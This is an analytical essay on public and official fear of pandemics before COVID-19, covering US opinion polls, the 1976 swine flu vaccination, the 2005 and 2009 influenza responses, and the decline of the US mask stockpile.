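Fiction had its clearest effect on President Bill Clinton. In 1998 he read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and was alarmed enough to ask officials how realistic it was. He also consulted scientists, and that year his administration asked Congress to fund the drug and vaccine reserve that became the Strategic National Stockpile. Fiction may therefore have helped to create the stockpile, but the novel was about an attack. People also make the disease, hide it or turn it into a weapon in *Outbreak*, *The Stand* and *Plague Inc.*

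### What Americans said they were afraid of

The most direct evidence on fear comes from Chapman University in California, which began asking Americans in 2014 how afraid they were of various things. Pandemics ranked fourth that year among natural disasters, behind storms, earthquakes and floods, according to *New poll reveals what Americans fear most* (2014). The researchers then changed the answer choices, and Chapman University (2015) advised against comparing the 2014 and 2015 results. From 2015, people could say they were "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid". The percentages below combine the top two answers.

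| Year | Pandemic or major epidemic | Rank | Biological warfare | Most common fear (corrupt officials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 34.3% | 15th of 88 | 40.9% | 58.0% |
| 2016 | 29.3% | 23rd of 79 | 34.8% | 60.6% |
| 2018 | 38.6% | 32nd of 95 | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| 2019 | 42.8% | 31st of 88 | 46.6% | 77.2% |

Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) found that about a third of 1,541 people surveyed a few months after the Ebola scare were afraid of a pandemic. A year later, in Chapman's *America's Top Fears 2016* (2016), the share had fallen below 30%, and more people were afraid of reptiles than of a pandemic.

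The share rose again in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018) and reached 42.8% in July 2019, the last survey before COVID-19. This looks like growing alarm about pandemics, but people were reporting more fear of nearly everything. As Sheth (2019), in *America's Top Fears 2019*, remarked, Americans were becoming more afraid in general. Between 2016 and 2019 fear of a nuclear attack rose 12 points, and fear of polluted oceans, rivers and lakes went from 30% to 68%. Fear of pandemics rose 13.5 points, yet pandemics fell eight places in the ranking. (The list changed a little each year, so the ranks are only roughly comparable.)

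In all four years, more people feared biological warfare than a pandemic, although influenza has killed far more people than biological weapons have. This is consistent with people fearing human-made hazards more than natural ones. But artificial intelligence is also human-made, and in 2015 only 22.2% said they were afraid of it, fewer than feared a pandemic.

It is hard to know how strongly people felt when they said they were "afraid". In 2015, 8.5% said they were afraid or very afraid of zombies. The surveys also had no questions about whether a pandemic seemed uncontrollable or a danger to future generations, so they can't show dread in Slovic's sense. They do show that many other things frightened more people than pandemics did.

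### Fear of the outbreak in the news

Poll questions repeated over many years help to separate worry about pandemics in general from worry about whatever disease was in the news. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether "the rapid spread of infectious diseases from country to country" was a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat to the US. *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat, Along With Terrorism* (Poushter and Fagan, 2020) reports that 66% chose "major threat" in 2001, 52% in 2014, 60% in 2016 and, with slightly shorter wording, 79% in March 2020.

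The 2001 figure was the highest before COVID-19, but it had little to do with pandemics. Pew Research Center's *More Think the U.S. Does 'Too Little' to Solve World Problems* (2014) links it to mad cow disease and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain. Foot-and-mouth infects livestock and hardly ever people. In August 2014, during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, concern was 14 points lower. Disease ranked sixth of nine threats in that survey of 1,501 adults, behind al-Qaeda, ISIS, the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea, and tension between Russia and its neighbors. Even between March 3 and 12, 2020, as the new coronavirus spread across several continents, only 73% called infectious disease a major threat, seven points more than in 2001. People seem to call threats "major" readily, so a high figure on this question is weak evidence of great fear.

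Pew has no US results on disease as a threat from 2017 to 2019. According to Courthouse News, its 2017 survey of almost 42,000 people in 38 countries covered eight possible threats, and disease wasn't one of them.

Gallup's question is better for this purpose because people have to think of the answer themselves. Nearly every year since 1999, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most urgent health problem facing the country. Gallup's *COVID-19 Still Widely Named as Biggest U.S. Health Problem* (2021) puts bird flu at 10% in 2005 and H1N1 at 16% in 2009, during the swine flu pandemic. Gallup's *Ebola Ranks Among Americans' Top Three Healthcare Concerns* reports that Ebola reached 17% in November 2014, when only one Ebola patient in the US was still in treatment. In an interview that WFDD carried, Gallup's editor in chief, Frank Newport, said the result reminded him of the influence of news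 coverage. A year later fewer than 1% named Ebola, as Becker's ASC Review (2015) noted. Mentions of bioterrorism had fallen just as fast, from 22% during the anthrax attacks of 2001 to 1% the next year. In November 2018 almost nobody named a virus of any kind, and two years later 69% did.

AIDS is the exception. Well over half of Americans named it in Gallup's 1987 poll, and it stayed at the top of the list through the 1990s, until treatment improved. So fear of a disease can last for years if it keeps killing people nearby.

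The same contrast appears between countries. In the spring of 2014, before Ebola became major international news, Pew asked 48,643 people in 44 countries which of five dangers was the greatest threat to the world. Pew Research Center's *Middle Easterners See Religious and Ethnic Hatred as Top Global Threat* (2014) reports that 44% in Uganda and 41% in Tanzania chose "AIDS and other infectious diseases", but only 7% in the US, 4% in Britain and 1% in Germany did. The figure was 2% in South Korea, which had a MERS outbreak a year later. Naming AIDS in the question probably lowered the figures in rich countries, where it was no longer an urgent worry, so those figures may understate concern about a new virus.

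Some people expected another epidemic but weren't very frightened of it. A June 2015 poll for the World Bank covered 4,000 members of the public and "opinion elites" in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the US. According to KFF's summary, 40% expected another epidemic like Ebola within ten years and 19% did not. Respondents ranked epidemics high among global concerns, after terrorism and climate change. The World Bank's *Are we prepared for the next global epidemic* adds that most weren't convinced their own country was ready.

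By May 2018 Americans seem to have been calmer. In a survey of 1,004 adults for the advocacy group Research!America, 34% agreed that an epidemic would reach the US within ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *95% of Americans think emerging infectious diseases in other countries will threaten*. In the same survey, 61% were very or somewhat confident that the federal government could prevent a major outbreak in the country (Research!America, 2018). People who believe that have little reason to demand more preparation. The two polls had different questions and populations, so the apparent drop in expectation may not be real.

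### Experts and officials

The people whose job was to think about pandemics worried much more steadily. In his 2015 TED talk, Gates said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war. He asked for a reserve of medical workers, regular rehearsals he called "germ games", and more research on vaccines and tests. By the end of 2019, 2.5 million people had watched the talk, about a quarter as many as had bought tickets to *Contagion* in the US. Tens of millions watched the talk after the pandemic began, which is partly why people now remember it as a warning that everyone heard.

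In February 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The name stood for a pathogen not yet known to infect people that could cause a serious international epidemic. The list also named SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases. The World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) presented a working group's findings on how to pay for preparedness. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned in *A World at Risk* of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy.

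US intelligence officials gave Congress similar warnings. In their annual threat assessments for 2017 and 2018, they wrote that a coronavirus like the one that causes MERS could cause a pandemic if it began to spread easily between people. In 2019 they wrote that the US and the world would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak. But the health passage in the 2019 assessment came after sections on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons, terrorism, space and organized crime.

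The British government gave pandemics far more prominence, putting influenza at the top of its public risk register. In the 2017 edition, officials estimated that a flu pandemic could sicken up to half the population and kill 20,000 to 750,000 people. For a new infectious disease other than influenza, they expected several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. This is good evidence for Mengesha and colleagues' view that governments prepare for the wrong event, because British officials took one kind of pandemic very seriously and thought another would be a minor emergency.

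None of these documents shows that officials were afraid, since an official can rate a hazard among the most serious without worrying about it. Some of the people giving warnings complained at the time that hardly anyone was listening. During the Ebola epidemic, Summers called awareness of pandemic risk much too low, according to *Global Health Threats of the 21st Century*, which adds that most official discussions and reports ignored the risk. People who campaign about a danger nearly always think it gets too little attention, but in this case the polls mostly support them.

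Even well-informed non-specialists worried more about pandemics when an outbreak was in the news. Every year the World Economic Forum asks several hundred business leaders, officials and academics to rate global risks. Its January 2015 report, published shortly after the worst of the Ebola epidemic, ranked infectious disease second for potential impact. The January 2020 report ranked it tenth for impact and did not include it in the top ten for likelihood.

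### Would the warnings stand out without hindsight?

After a disaster, it is easy to find someone who predicted it, because experts warn about many things and people rarely collect old talks about disasters that never came. We can't tell from a collection of correct pandemic warnings whether pandemics stood out from other feared disasters at the time, or whether the people who gave those warnings knew something that other alarmed experts didn't.

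Documents from before 2020 that compared many hazards are a fairer test, and their results are mixed. Pandemic influenza ranked first in the British register, which also covered flooding, space weather and cyberattacks. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked infectious disease tenth for impact. The 2019 US assessment covered many dangers, including the international race to develop AI, and pandemics did not appear near the front.

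In an older survey, from 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely various hazards were to kill at least a million people before 2100. The median answer was 60% for a natural pandemic, 30% for an engineered pandemic, 30% for nuclear war, 25% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and 10% for superintelligent AI. Only war in general scored higher than a natural pandemic. COVID-19 killed more than a million people within a year, so the forecast for a natural pandemic did well if the virus had a natural origin, which is still in dispute. However, the participants were few and had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and most of their other forecasts are still unresolved. They ranked the risks of human extinction very differently, giving 5% to AI and 0.05% to a natural pandemic.

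Specialists in pandemics also warned of disasters that didn't happen. In September 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' work on bird flu, said that a flu pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. H5N1, the bird flu virus behind the concern, killed about 455 people known to WHO from 2003 through 2019. Nabarro was describing what might happen if the virus changed, so strictly speaking he wasn't wrong, but people who remembered the headlines had some excuse for discounting later ones.

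Hindsight has probably made Gates and others look more prophetic than they were, but their warnings were reasonable because they rested mainly on how often pandemics happen. If about four arrive per century, the chance of at least one in any given decade is about a third. Someone who repeated the warning every year would eventually be right, and the warning would have been sensible in the quiet years too. Warnings of AI catastrophe aren't based on any such frequency, so the pandemic experts' success gives little reason to trust the AI experts.

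### Who was afraid, and for how long

A fairly small group of specialists worried strongly about pandemics for decades. Officials in Britain and the US agreed with them on paper, though in Britain mainly about influenza. Most people in rich countries were mildly concerned and became more worried when an outbreak was in the news, but the added worry was usually gone within a year. Fear seems to have been steadier mainly where an infectious disease was already killing many people, as with AIDS in the US in the late 1980s and in East Africa for much longer.

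The public dreaded pandemics only now and then, so it is hard to argue from them that dread fails to protect people. This also weakens pandemics as an example against those who discount the present alarm about AI. Wiener's account holds up better, although he would have to explain why the public forgot several recent outbreaks so quickly. Researchers can study the short periods of real fear to see whether frightened governments do too little, too much or the wrong thing.

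## What governments did when fear was high: 1976, 2005 and 2009

Three times between 1976 and 2009, governments in the US and Europe spent heavily because they feared an influenza catastrophe that did not come. These cases are the best evidence in the history of pandemics for the view that dread causes overreaction. They are a one-sided sample because they leave out the times when governments acted too late, but they show what officials do when they are alarmed.

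### 1976: vaccinating a country in advance

In early February 1976, an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, who was ill but had refused hospital care, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine influenza virus in samples from him and three other men. Later tests suggested as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many specialists also thought pandemics came about once a decade, and the last had been in 1968. But by early March, investigators had found no sign that the virus was spreading between people outside Fort Dix.

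Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, used files and interviews to reconstruct the decisions that followed, at the request of the next health secretary. In their account, the danger sounded greater each time one official described it to another. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on March 10, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. Few expected the disease to be as severe as in 1918. An adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 2%, and the chance that it would then be as bad as 1918 at 2%, would have put the chance of a repeat of 1918 at 1 in 2,500. On March 13 the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo calling widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, told the president's budget director that the 1918 virus would return in the fall and was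 projected to kill a million Americans.

Who brought up the 1918 pandemic is still in dispute. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) maintain that the CDC deliberately played it down and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But the second fact on Sencer's own list was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919.

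The officials were also in a hurry because manufacturers, who grew influenza vaccine in hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilized the eggs. Sencer gave the government two weeks to decide. Only making the vaccine was that urgent, but he tied it to a decision to inject everyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make officials stop and store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage, because immunity took two weeks to develop and air travelers could spread the virus across the country sooner.

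President Gerald Ford announced the program in March, and Congress provided $135 million. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government took on the risk of lawsuits. Congress agreed in August, after an illness that looked at first like influenza killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. The illness turned out to be something new, Legionnaires' disease. Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that the bill would have passed without that scare.

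Clinics began giving injections on October 1 and reached more than 40 million civilians by mid-December, about a fifth of the population. No pandemic came, and apart from people who had caught the virus from pigs, doctors found one case, in Missouri. They also began to see Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, in recently vaccinated people, and the government suspended the program on December 16. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), 532 of the 1,098 people who developed the syndrome that season had recently been vaccinated. The study put the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported 25 deaths. GAO found that by mid-December 1978 the government had paid 11 claims, totaling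 about $36,600, and people had filed another 3,329, totaling about $3.2 billion.

### Bad decisions and unneeded precautions

Whether the 1976 program was a mistake depends on what people knew when they decided on it. The pandemic never came, but a precaution can be a good decision even if it turns out to be unneeded, just as insuring a house can be when there is no fire.

Imagine a country with a 2% chance of a severe pandemic each year. On average it will have one such pandemic every 50 years, with 49 quiet years in between. Suppose that a pandemic would cost $500 billion, and that spending $1 billion a year on preparation would reduce the damage by a fifth. The expected saving each year is then

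0.02 × 0.2 × $500 billion = $2 billion,

or twice the cost. The country should spend the money, and yet in 98 years out of 100 it will seem to have wasted it. A health minister who serves for five years has a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of leaving office with no pandemic to show for the expense. Even after 30 years the chance that none has struck is about 55%. An auditor would then find $30 billion spent and nothing prevented, although the policy had been right all along.

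Anyone can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any wasteful spending, by saying that disaster might have struck. Whether the spending was justified also depends on how likely the disaster seemed at the time, and on whether a cheaper or safer option would have protected people nearly as well.

On that basis, buying the vaccine in 1976 was a good decision. The advisers' lowest estimate of the chance of a pandemic was 2%. The 1968 pandemic killed about 34,000 Americans, according to Troy's *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*, so a 2% chance of one no worse than that gives 680 expected deaths. If vaccinating everyone would have prevented half of them, the program would have cost about $400,000 per expected life saved. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is well below what US agencies will pay to save a life today.

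Injecting people before a second outbreak is harder to defend. Officials later put the risk of dying from the vaccine at about 1 in 2 million, so vaccinating 200 million people would have killed roughly 100. On the assumptions above, the vaccine could have saved 17,000 people in a pandemic. The injections would have prevented more deaths than they caused only if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%. In March even the doubters thought it was higher than that. By October the southern hemisphere had gone a whole winter without an outbreak, and the chance must have fallen, though nobody can say by how much. Officials couldn't have known the exact risk from the vaccine, but they could have expected that injecting 200 million people would reveal some side effect.

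Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have made the vaccine and waited for a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. Sencer and Millar reply that the 1918 virus also seemed to subside between spring and late summer, and that it is better to do too much when lives are at stake. They have a point about speed, since ten weeks of vaccination reached only a fifth of the country. Several state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone in two months if swine flu had reappeared, because people move faster when they can see the danger, and they may have been right. The clearer mistake was that nobody had decided in advance what evidence would change the plan, so the program continued until people fell ill from it.

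### 2005: money before the outbreak

By 2005 the worry was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half the people known to have caught it. A Congressional Research Service report (2005) compared the strain's severity to that of the 1918 influenza. But President George W. Bush acknowledged that it was "still primarily an animal disease" and would cause a pandemic only if it began to spread easily between people (CIDRAP News, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005). Hurricane Katrina had struck New Orleans two months earlier, and people still remembered how poorly the government had prepared for it (Route Fifty, *Bush sets strategy for dealing with flu pandemic*, 2005).

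On November 1 Bush announced a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency money. He argued that it would be too late to prepare once a pandemic had appeared, and called SARS a "preview" of the damage, according to Capital News Service's *Bush Asks for $7 Billion for Flu Pandemic Plan* (2005). The largest item in the White House's fact sheet on the request, *Safeguarding America Against Pandemic Influenza* (2005), was $2.8 billion to speed up the development of vaccines grown in cell cultures. These vaccines wouldn't depend on the egg supply that had forced Ford to decide in a hurry. The White House also requested $800 million for new treatments and $251 million to detect and contain outbreaks abroad.

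Congress wasn't in a panic. California Healthline's *Bush Releases $7.1B Pandemic Flu Preparation Plan* reported that Jeb Hensarling, a Republican congressman from Texas, said he was not yet convinced that an emergency bill was necessary. Congress approved $3.8 billion in December and had provided $6.1 billion for the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). The $6.1 billion came to about $20 for each American.

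H5N1 never began to spread easily between people, so the country didn't need the precaution for its original purpose. It was still a better decision than the one in 1976. Most of the money went to research, manufacturing and supplies, which harmed nobody and could be useful against other strains. The government spent some of it on masks that it handed out during a different pandemic in 2009. The new vaccine technology took longer, and US regulators didn't license a cell-grown influenza vaccine until 2012.

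These events don't fit well with the theory that dread causes overreaction. A vivid threat frightened politicians, as the theory requires, but they spent a moderate amount on things experts had wanted for years. Fear can evidently produce sensible policy when somebody already has a list of useful things to buy.

### 2009: a pandemic milder than the plans

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from North America to the rest of the world, and on June 11 WHO declared a pandemic. For most people the illness was mild. Troy's table gives 18,500 deaths worldwide, a WHO figure, but it also gives between 8,870 and 18,300 deaths in the US alone. That would put between 48% and 99% of the world's deaths in one country, which is not believable. WHO had counted only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Researchers led by the CDC later estimated that about 150,000 to 575,000 people had died worldwide,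 still well below the 1 million that Troy's table gives for 1968.

France's response became the best-known example of excess. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered about 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 64 million, assuming each person would need two. European regulators then indicated that one would be enough. Bachelot told an inquiry by the lower house of parliament that she had therefore canceled 50 million doses on January 4, 2010. The other 44 million arrived, and the French used 13.4% of them. By the end of 2011 the government had incinerated more than 19 million doses, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks*.

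Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes* reported that France's Court of Auditors put the cost of the H1N1 vaccination campaign at €662.6 million, compared with the €510 million Bachelot had announced. Only 5.36 million people, under 8.5% of the population, got the vaccine. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Propositions pour renforcer le rôle des médecins*, members of the National Assembly's inquiry called the campaign a public health failure, partly because it had left out family doctors and other health professionals.

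Ordering the vaccine was reasonable, since nobody knew that summer whether the virus would become more dangerous, or that one dose would be enough. But France signed bad contracts. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins* reported auditors' complaints that the contracts had no clauses allowing France to adjust the order if delivery dates or the number of doses needed changed. France had to cancel unilaterally and compensate the manufacturers with €48.5 million. This came to about €1 per canceled dose, compared with about €7 for each delivered dose, so even canceling late was much cheaper than taking the vaccine. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un pilotage interministériel à revoir* reported that a Senate inquiry thought France should have canceled sooner and canceled more doses.

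The government argued that its critics were judging after the fact. In testimony to the Assemblée nationale, it compared people who dismissed H1N1 as a trivial flu to people who would call a storm that killed hundreds a gust of wind. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the pandemic was mild, but it doesn't answer the auditors, because the government knew how uncertain it was when it signed the contracts.

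WHO came under attack at the same time. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators separate from the European Union, held an inquiry under Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), Flynn blamed WHO, the EU and national governments for wasting large sums and spreading unjustified fear. When he presented it, he called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*. The Assembly's resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), also found "grave shortcomings" in how openly decisions were made. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reported that the resolution passed by 60 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. About four-fifths of the Assembly's 318 members did not vote.

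Flynn was right about secrecy, since WHO had not published the names of the experts who advised it on the emergency. His claim that there had been no pandemic was weaker, because the virus was new, had spread around the world, and killed a great many people, often young ones. WHO commissioned its own review, which Fineberg chaired more than thirty years after writing about 1976. In 2011 his committee criticized the secrecy and the lack of a good measure of severity, but found no evidence of misconduct. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

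Inside Story described a different explanation from two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau. They argued that WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before H1N1 appeared, and had then stuck rigidly to plans it had written earlier. WHO said its formal definition had always been based on spread. Many of WHO's earlier plans dated from the H5N1 scare, when officials expected something much deadlier. This supports Mengesha and colleagues' view that governments prepare for a particular event, and it suggests that plans written in fear of one outbreak can lead to an excessive response to a milder one.

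### Officials feared blame, and the public stayed calm

In these episodes the public was less alarmed than the people in charge, whereas Breyer's account of overreaction begins with a frightened public demanding protection. A Gallup poll in August 1976 found that 93% of Americans had heard of the swine flu program, but only 53% planned to get the shot, and far fewer got it. In France, more than nine in ten people did not get the vaccine during the 2009 pandemic.

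Officials seem to have mainly feared being blamed. When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was in 1976, an aide told him the probability was unknown. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that action was then inevitable, because no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too low. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. In 2005, Bush had just seen his government's reputation suffer because it was unprepared for Katrina. In France, the chairman of the Assemblée's inquiry, Jean-Christophe Lagarde, said the government had set up an excessive process in 2009 so that nobody could find it at fault, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Premières auditions à l'Assemblée nationale*. The inquiry's likely rapporteur, a doctor from the governing party, disagreed.

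This explanation is close to Sunstein's theory, in which officials gain by acting, but it predicts action under narrower conditions. Officials can expect blame if they ignore a public warning about a particular virus and people die. They usually have no reason to fear blame for letting a general reserve run down in a quiet year, because hardly anyone is watching. Fear of blame could therefore lead the same government to buy too much vaccine one year and too few masks the next.

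### How each episode affected the next warning

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Signs of this appeared almost at once. The government replaced Sencer in February 1977, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a later influenza proposal because it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against influenza vaccination.

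Yet the program also put influenza on the government's agenda. By 1978 the new health secretary had endorsed annual federal support for vaccinating people at high risk, which specialists had wanted for years. The experience of 1976 didn't stop Bush from asking for fifty times as much money in 2005, before adjusting for inflation. Health agencies also watched for Guillain-Barré syndrome during the 2009 campaign because they remembered 1976, according to *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries.

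The 2005 program produced no comparable scandal, probably because it injured nobody and left no widely reported surplus of vaccine. The 2009 backlash may have done more harm. WHO waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over Ebola, and some critics suspected that the accusations of 2010 had made it cautious. In France, some people blame the mockery of Bachelot for the later decline of the country's mask reserve, though budget cuts and changes in who was responsible for masks would also help explain it. When COVID-19 arrived, many French commentators decided that she had been right, although her contracts had been badly drafted.

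None of the three episodes led to the kind of permanent restrictions that Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame on Three Mile Island. Governments mostly bought vaccines, drugs and masks. These supplies expire, so a stockpile lasts only if someone keeps paying to replace them.

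## What happened to budgets and stockpiles

The 2005 influenza program gave the United States its first large reserve of respirators. The decline of that reserve is among the best-documented losses of pandemic preparedness, and it can be traced purchase by purchase.

### The American mask reserve

On November 9, 2005, eight days after Bush announced his strategy, the Department of Health and Human Services advertised for 50 million N95s and 50 million looser procedure masks (*MASKS, N95 AND PROCEDURE*, 2005). Suppliers had 16 days to reply. The government bought 104 million N95s and 52 million simpler masks with its 2006 money. Patel and colleagues describe the purchase as a first step toward closing a large gap.

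Respirators have a limited shelf life because the elastic and nose band can deteriorate. 3M advised hospitals to store its common health care models for no more than five years, according to Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*. Much of the 2006 purchase would therefore have been near or past that limit by 2011 even without a pandemic, so handing most of it out in 2009 was a good use of it.

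The government then distributed about 85 million N95s, which Patel and colleagues put at 75% of the stock. That implies a stock of about 113 million, so officials had probably bought more since 2006, and about 28 million should have remained. The health department counted about 12 million usable N95s and 5 million expired ones in March 2020, The Press Democrat reported. Officials had presumably thrown away the other 11 million or so as they aged.

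The government bought almost no replacements. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found no purchase of protective equipment for the stockpile worth more than $1 million between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. In mid-2009, the manufacturers' trade group, which had a financial interest in mask sales, had already called for immediate restocking. The association of state health officials, which had no such interest, recommended the same in a federally funded 2010 report.

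The health department placed its first bulk order of the pandemic for N95s on March 12, 2020, with no large deliveries due until the end of April. By April 8, the federal stockpile had already given out about 90% of its protective equipment, according to *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020).

### The budget decisions in between

In 2011 the Obama administration asked Congress for $655 million for the stockpile in fiscal year 2012, about 10% more than the year before. Republicans had just won the House and wanted to cut spending. Denny Rehberg, the Montana Republican whose subcommittee handled the stockpile, proposed $522.5 million, and the Senate proposed $561 million. Congress settled on $534 million, $121 million less than the request, according to ProPublica.

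The next year the administration itself asked for only $486 million and blamed the fiscal climate. Congress had also failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit, which triggered automatic cuts across most of the government, known as sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) lists $478 million in stockpile funding for fiscal year 2013, while GAO gives $522 million. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, annual funding fell 24% between 2010 and 2013 after adjusting for inflation, and had recovered about half the loss by 2019.

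Rehberg told ProPublica that nobody could have predicted a health crisis requiring a bigger stockpile. This is a weak defense, since a pandemic had used up most of the mask reserve only two years before the vote. He seems to have been less sure at the time, because when the administration proposed its own cut, he asked how such a large reduction could not affect the country's preparedness. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, answered that officials would give priority to replacing expiring drugs such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments.

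The government had a reasonable case for putting those drugs first. Hospitals buy masks every day, but hardly anyone except the government buys smallpox vaccine, and a company that loses its only large customer may stop making the product. GAO found that between 2015 and 2021 the government spent $1.7 billion on four anthrax and smallpox products from one manufacturer, over a third of its spending on supplies for the stockpile. Experts had recommended buying them partly to keep the production lines open. Anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so replacing old stock used up much of each year's money, leaving less for anything new.

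This reasoning works for a local attack, when hospitals elsewhere can spare masks. In a pandemic, every hospital orders them at once. Officials could have seen this problem before COVID-19, because mask orders in 2009 had a backlog of two to three years.

The review process didn't correct the mistake. Each year, federal experts scored products on five criteria, including usefulness against several threats, on which masks should have done well. But most expert teams dealt with only one kind of threat each, and the reviews stopped for three years after 2016 because a reorganization had left nobody responsible for completing them.

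### What it would have cost to replace the masks

In July 2006 the government's contract price for a common 3M N95 was $9.95 a box, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Revised N95 Mask Memo for VISNs July 2006* (2006). The boxes apparently held 20, so each mask cost about 50 cents. Hospital Employee Health's *Cost-Benefit Comparison of Respirators* (2008) gives a range of $0.50 to $1.20 each. Even in May 2020, during the shortage, the government paid $6.62 million for about 7.07 million N95s, or 94 cents each, according to ProPublica's record of the contract.

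Replacing 85 million N95s at $0.50 to $1.20 each would have cost $42 million to $102 million, or $8 million to $20 million a year over a five-year shelf life. About a third of the stockpile's spending goes on storage, transport and staff. Including those costs, the total would have been perhaps $13 million to $31 million a year, or 2% to 6% of the 2012 budget. Selling masks to hospitals before they expire would have recovered some of the cost, but the stockpile has no legal power to do this.

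ProPublica traces the shortages of 2020 to the budget fights of the Obama years. It calculates that the stockpile would have received $321 million more if Congress had kept funding at the 2010 level, enough to replace the masks at least three times over. But the reduced budget could also have covered the masks. The cuts made the choice harder, and officials spent the money on other things. Nothing suggests that they would have spent the extra money on masks.

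A refilled reserve of about 100 million N95s would still have run out quickly, because it would have covered only 3% to 6% of the 1.7 billion to 3.5 billion that US health workers might need in a severe influenza pandemic. The Congressional Research Service also concludes that demand would probably have exceeded a fully restored stock, which its managers saw as a short-term buffer. Holding enough for that need would have cost $850 million to $4.2 billion every five years, excluding storage. That is $170 million to $840 million a year, when the stockpile's whole budget was about $600 million. Not spending that much is hard to call neglect without considering what else the money would have bought. Failing to spend about $20 million a year to keep the supply the country already had is much harder to defend.

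The official requirement also varied. The American Hospital Association's *ASPR project aims to speed respirator production in emergency* (2015) reports a CDC estimate of at least 90 million N95s over 42 days, which the 2006 reserve would have met. The later estimate is 19 to 39 times higher. A whole pandemic lasts longer than six weeks, but the length alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Whether a government passes the stated-requirement test can therefore depend on which of its own estimates is used.

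Officials looked for cheaper alternatives to stockpiling masks. In December 2015 the health department paid for work on a faster way to make N95s. Existing machines made up to 150,000 a day, so producing 90 million in 42 days would take about 14 machines. The Washington Post reported in April 2020 that the contractor had delivered a design for a much faster machine in 2018, but that the government had not paid to build it. The Veterans Administration bought 180,000 reusable rubber respirators, a purchase Relias Media mentions as part of a wider move away from disposable ones. Both ideas were sensible, but by 2020 neither had been carried out on a large enough scale.

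### A growing stockpile aimed at other threats

The mask reserve is a misleading guide to the stockpile as a whole, which had ample support in Congress. According to ProPublica, Congress gave the stockpile $1.93 billion over several years under President Trump, when the White House had asked for $1.77 billion. GAO found that in most years since 2009, the stockpile received at least as much as the president requested.

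Its second source of money was Project BioShield, which Congress set up in 2004 to pay for drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including some that regulators have not yet approved. Annual funding from the two sources combined rose 54%, from $912 million in 2014 to $1.41 billion in 2019, in 2021 dollars, based on Congressional Research Service figures.

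About three-quarters of the money for supplies went to anthrax and smallpox. Between 2015 and 2021, protective equipment got about $6 million out of $4.8 billion, excluding emergency money for COVID-19.

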